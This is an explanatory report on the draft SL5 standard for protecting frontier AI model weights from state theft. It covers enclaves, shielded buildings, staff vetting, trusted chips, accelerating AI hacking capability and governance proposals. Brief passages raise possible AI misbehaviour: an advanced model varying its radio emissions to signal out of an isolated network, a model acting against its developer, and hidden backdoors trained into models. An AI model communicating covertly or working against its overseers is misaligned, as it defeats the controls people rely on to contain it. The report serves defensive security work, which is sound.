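None of the frameworks described so far includes an explicit promise to stop a state that has made stealing a model one of its top priorities. RAND calls this level of protection SL5 and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet provide it. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the protection may arrive after the models that need it most.

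### Who wrote the standard and what it covers

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip makers among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The people named helped inform the work but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

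The draft extends NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves some choices to each organisation, such as which actions need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues make those choices for an AI developer and add further guidance. The draft requires two people to approve operations on a protected model's weights, at least one of whom must hold the highest clearance. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what it would have to change.

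This version leaves out most of what SL5 requires. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because a company cannot add them at short notice. The task force wants a developer to prepare these early so that it could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, without having to work under the full rules from the start.

The draft covers models, research methods and software. It also covers the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's answers, which a competitor could use to copy its abilities. The developer decides which models are dangerous enough to need protection, so it could follow the standard and still leave an important model without the standard's protections.

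### Four demanding requirements

#### Weight enclaves

Protected models run on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in enclaves, smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Training, running and studying a protected model all happen inside an enclave, where computers run only code that the developer has tested and signed.

Each enclave has a limit on outgoing data built into its hardware, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. To stay under the limit, a developer could shorten the model's answers before they leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the answers the company needs, and the draft does not set a figure.

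These rules could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, because the computers normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites once a day on physical drives.

The rules also appear to prevent a developer from selling direct access to a protected model. RAND's 2024 version of SL5 made an exception for serving users, but the new draft prohibits all outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from research inside the company. A developer that still depends on sales would find the rule much harder to accept.

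#### Shielded buildings

The whole protected network has to sit in areas built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for secret work. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in unnoticed. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data they are processing, so both the building and the racks that hold protected models need shielding. The rack shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues also want to guard against an advanced model that deliberately varies these signals to communicate.

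The company's own chief security officer or site manager can certify the building without approval from government inspectors. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

#### Vetted staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background disclosure modelled on the form for US security clearances. At the highest level, the company also interviews the employee and their references, repeats the checks every 13 months, closely monitors work on sensitive systems, and restricts what the employee can do after leaving.

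Only people at this level can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A senior researcher one level below would need an escort throughout a visit.

A company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. It can use only sources that are legal for private employers, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues say that adequate vetting against state spies may need government involvement.

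#### Chips that do not trust their host

An ordinary computer, called the host, normally controls an AI chip. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read data in the chip's memory. At SL5, the chip itself must block that access, so that confidential computing does not depend on the host.

The chip also has to detect physical tampering and run only signed code. Even signed code can be dangerous, because an attacker might combine harmless operations to leak data. The developer therefore has to control the order of operations or allow only combinations it has checked.

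According to the draft, current chips do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips are generally not designed to stop physical attacks. A developer has to persuade chip makers to add the missing features before they finalise a design, and new hardware security takes years to develop.

### Buildings take years and models change in months

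Thiergart and colleagues describe a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". If that happened, the task force's target date would be roughly one to three years too late. Anthropic was describing a possibility, not a firm forecast, but a security team has to start building before it knows whether that possibility will come true.

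AI's hacking ability is also improving quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, estimated in February 2026 that hacking ability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months.

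These figures measure the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, judged by how long a human expert would need. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts.

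| Type of task | Source of estimate | Doubling time | Approximate growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, estimated in November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 months | 8 times |
| Hacking since 2024 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 5.7 months | 19 times |
| Hacking since late 2024 | AI Security Institute | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| Software engineering since late 2024 | METR's results, analysed by the AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 53 times |

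The last column only illustrates how much the doubling time matters to a two-year project. A model that can complete tasks 34 times as long is not necessarily 34 times as dangerous. The institute's estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and experts estimated the length of many tasks without timing anyone. But leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, compared with 4.7 months for the full set. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved faster than the trend, so a doubling time of four months or less is plausible.

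The latest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, which reports that two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, about two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network imitated a company that produces sensitive commercial research, which makes the test especially relevant to AI developers.

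Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. That is a twentieth of the budget RAND allowed an amateur attacker in 2024. The comparison exaggerates what amateurs can do today, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

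Even so, RAND's attacker classes probably need updating. A company that built SL3 defences against the crime syndicates of 2024 may now face syndicates with much better tools. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, says that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Companies also have less time to fix known flaws. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

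### Where developers stand now

No public test has established any developer's security level, so the available estimates rely on judgement. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate because the companies did not publish their levels.

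In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described frontier developers' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but gave no test or scoring method for this estimate. As evidence that some had gone further, it pointed to Anthropic's list of approved software, which RAND recommends at SL4. It also mentioned Anthropic's egress limits, though these worked through the network, while SL4 requires hardware limits.

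Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* (May 2026) was less favourable, saying that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. This implies that most had not reliably reached SL3, which should stop crime syndicates.

SL3 reasonably describes the controls that leading developers say they have, but it probably overstates their ability to stop attackers. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover some of the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop.

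If developers rose from SL2 to SL3 in about a year, the same pace would take them to SL5 around the middle of 2028, in line with the task force's target. But the estimates come from different people, and each further level is harder to reach, because a company can install new monitoring software in weeks but cannot quickly obtain a chip that nobody has designed yet.

### Why developers do not move faster

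Long construction times would make SL5 late even if every developer wanted it, but they do not explain why developers also postpone simpler improvements.

#### Lost productivity

Security often slows research. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes would have a prohibitive cost for AI companies. Moving engineers to remote data centres would also be difficult, because few want to live there. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how attackers could tamper with models, Banerjee and Aarne say that many protective measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them.

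This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly expert opinion. Anthropic measured the slowdown in its trial of isolated working but did not publish the result. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is avoiding a 5% slowdown or a 50% one.

#### Competition

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition makes the problem worse. A developer that spends months on security may fall behind one that does not, and part of the benefit of that security goes to the public instead of the company.

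Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Regulators introduced those rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection. AI may not need the same treatment, because AI developers have a strong commercial reason to protect expensive models and many can afford good security.

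Developers' own statements are better evidence that competition matters. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a competitor does less. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a 2026 project brief, describes developers' security teams as seeking better protection while "trying to avoid slowing down development".

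#### More staff and suppliers

A growing company has more people to vet, more computers to protect and more suppliers that could let an attacker in. Anthropic's security team consisted of two part-time people in 2022, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by an early member of the team. By 2025, the team was much larger but also had far more to defend.

Hiring is international, which makes vetting harder. Thiergart said AI companies employ many people who are not US citizens and could not easily replace them, and that US clearances take too long for the industry. Suppliers have their own suppliers, and the SL5 draft would require checks several steps down that chain. The Cathedral intrusion shows that ordinary business software can give attackers a way in. But these examples do not measure how much growth weakens security overall, since a larger company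 can also afford better defences.

#### Weak legal pressure

*Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in 2026 that the US government would force developers to improve their security. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security and an executive order on AI innovation and security that June. *Lawfare* reported in October that the order's framework for giving the government access to new models was voluntary.

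A company can comply with both California's law and the EU Code and still be far from SL5, since neither requires protection from the most capable states.

A lack of legal pressure is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay, because no law could have produced suitable chips or buildings quickly. Legal pressure matters more for improvements that are already possible, because a deadline that applied to every large developer would reduce the commercial disadvantage of making them.

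### Objections to pursuing SL5

#### AI also helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses. The AI Security Institute says cyber defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends AI systems that constantly look for flaws and repair them before attackers can exploit them.

Frontier developers should gain more from this than most organisations because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated testing system matched or beat the best human attacks on its biological weapons filters in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the contests for human attackers had taken weeks or months. The tests covered misuse of models, not theft, but similar systems could search a company's network for weaknesses.

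AI will probably help most with software and monitoring. Secure facilities will still take time to build, and a company will still have to decide whom to trust with its weights. Defenders also have to install fixes without breaking important systems, while an attacker can exploit a single remaining flaw.

#### No defence may stop a determined state

Some of RAND's experts doubted that top-priority state operations could be stopped, and the SL5 draft adds to those doubts. It calls the best methods for detecting poisoned data insufficient against sophisticated attackers and questions whether private vetting is adequate. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether even two encryption devices from different suppliers could protect a long-distance connection from a state.

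The draft aims only for protection that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. Even partial success would be useful, because a state can mount only a few such operations at once. If better security turned a routine theft into a billion-dollar project, some states would give up and others would have to choose fewer targets. The danger is that a company adopts only the cheaper half of the measures, calls the result SL5, and then trains models that would be acceptable only with real SL5 security.

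#### Stolen weights age quickly

A stolen model may soon be worth little more than one anybody can download. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

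This weakens the case for protecting an old model at great expense. It also makes egress limits more useful, because open developers may match a model before a slow theft is complete. But the institute measures the gap from a closed model's public release, so stealing an unreleased model could give a thief a longer lead. A few months could matter greatly if the model speeds up AI research.

Thiergart argued that if two countries were equally advanced in automated AI research, each would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. Protection against tampering would then remain valuable even if stolen weights gave little advantage.

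#### Competitors can copy a model through its answers

A competitor can gain some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

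If that is right, Anthropic could have protected its weights perfectly and still lost valuable capabilities. An egress limit would not have helped, because Anthropic was sending the answers to accounts it believed belonged to customers. Stronger identity checks and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions are more direct defenses against this.

Distillation is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on weights, but it does not make SL5 pointless. Outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it, and they cannot query an internal model on an isolated network, where SL5 would matter most.

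#### Secrecy can slow safety research

Under the SL5 draft, researchers who study a protected model's inner workings would have to work inside an enclave, without the interactive coding tools they normally use to try an idea and adjust it immediately. They would have to test and sign each piece of code before running it there. Outside researchers could face even longer delays, since they would need clearance or a constant escort.

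Banerjee and Aarne explain that someone who only questions a model is unlikely to find a carefully hidden backdoor, a secret behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. Examining the weights gives a better chance. Rules that make this examination too slow could protect a model from theft while leaving existing sabotage undiscovered.

Developers could reduce the burden by doing early experiments on less dangerous models and saving the enclave for final checks, but this would not work for behaviour that appears only in the most capable model. Security staff therefore need to design the enclave with safety researchers rather than just give them access once it is built.

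### Proposals for closing the gap

#### Protect dangerous internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger protection for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public model. The minimum would be roughly SL4, which is enough to stop a standard operation by a leading state. A company would first list its internal models, including specialised versions it never plans to release, and then check automatically which ones need a full risk assessment.

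The assessment would cover the model's abilities, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and what would happen if the model itself acted against the company. A model without safeguards might need stronger protection than an equally capable one that customers can use.

Isolating a model that a company trained to misbehave would cause fairly little disruption if only a small team studies it. Isolating the model that most researchers use every day would be much more disruptive, but also more important. Starting with the small team would let the company test its controls before imposing them on everyone. The article also recommends asking staff which restrictions they could work with, because controls that drive researchers away may not last.

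#### Share the research

Developers need many of the same chips, buildings and monitoring tools, so they could share the cost of designing them. The SL5 Task Force already brings their security staff together. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that rich AI companies and their owners fund more of this work and publish the tools when it is safe.

Banerjee and Aarne want research into protections that interfere less with daily work. This could be especially useful because cheaper or less annoying controls are easier to adopt, even when no law requires them. But if every developer bought the same isolation system, one flaw could expose them all, so the industry would need independent testing and more than one supplier.

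#### Use what governments know

Governments have experience and powers that companies lack. Mitch and colleagues suggest that US agencies share intelligence about attackers with developers, test their defences, and give them access to government vetting programmes. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that the government should help developers prepare for national security risks. Rosen and Covino recommend an NSA partnership for detecting threats, standards for high-security data centres, and a small trial to measure the cost of running a model in such a data centre.

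Mitch and colleagues also compare four ways of governing security across the industry:

| Approach | Who takes part | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Government approves developers for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its members | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
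| Companies regulate themselves with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

They do not recommend one approach for every circumstance. Someone who thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe has good reason to accept the heavier burden of compulsory standards. Those standards could also favour large companies and slow American developers relative to foreign ones. Applying the rules only to the most dangerous models would reduce both problems, provided the government could find out which internal models exist.

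Incentives could help before a law is ready. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Like the task force, it aims to make SL5 available in case the country decides it needs it.

None of these proposals can guarantee SL5 by early 2027. If a developer builds dangerous models before it reaches SL5, it can close the gap only by delaying or restricting them. In 2026, OpenAI briefly held back a large training run until its new requirements were in place. Waiting years for secure buildings and chips would be much harder for one company whose competitors carried on, so a delay that long would probably require an agreement among developers or a law covering them all.
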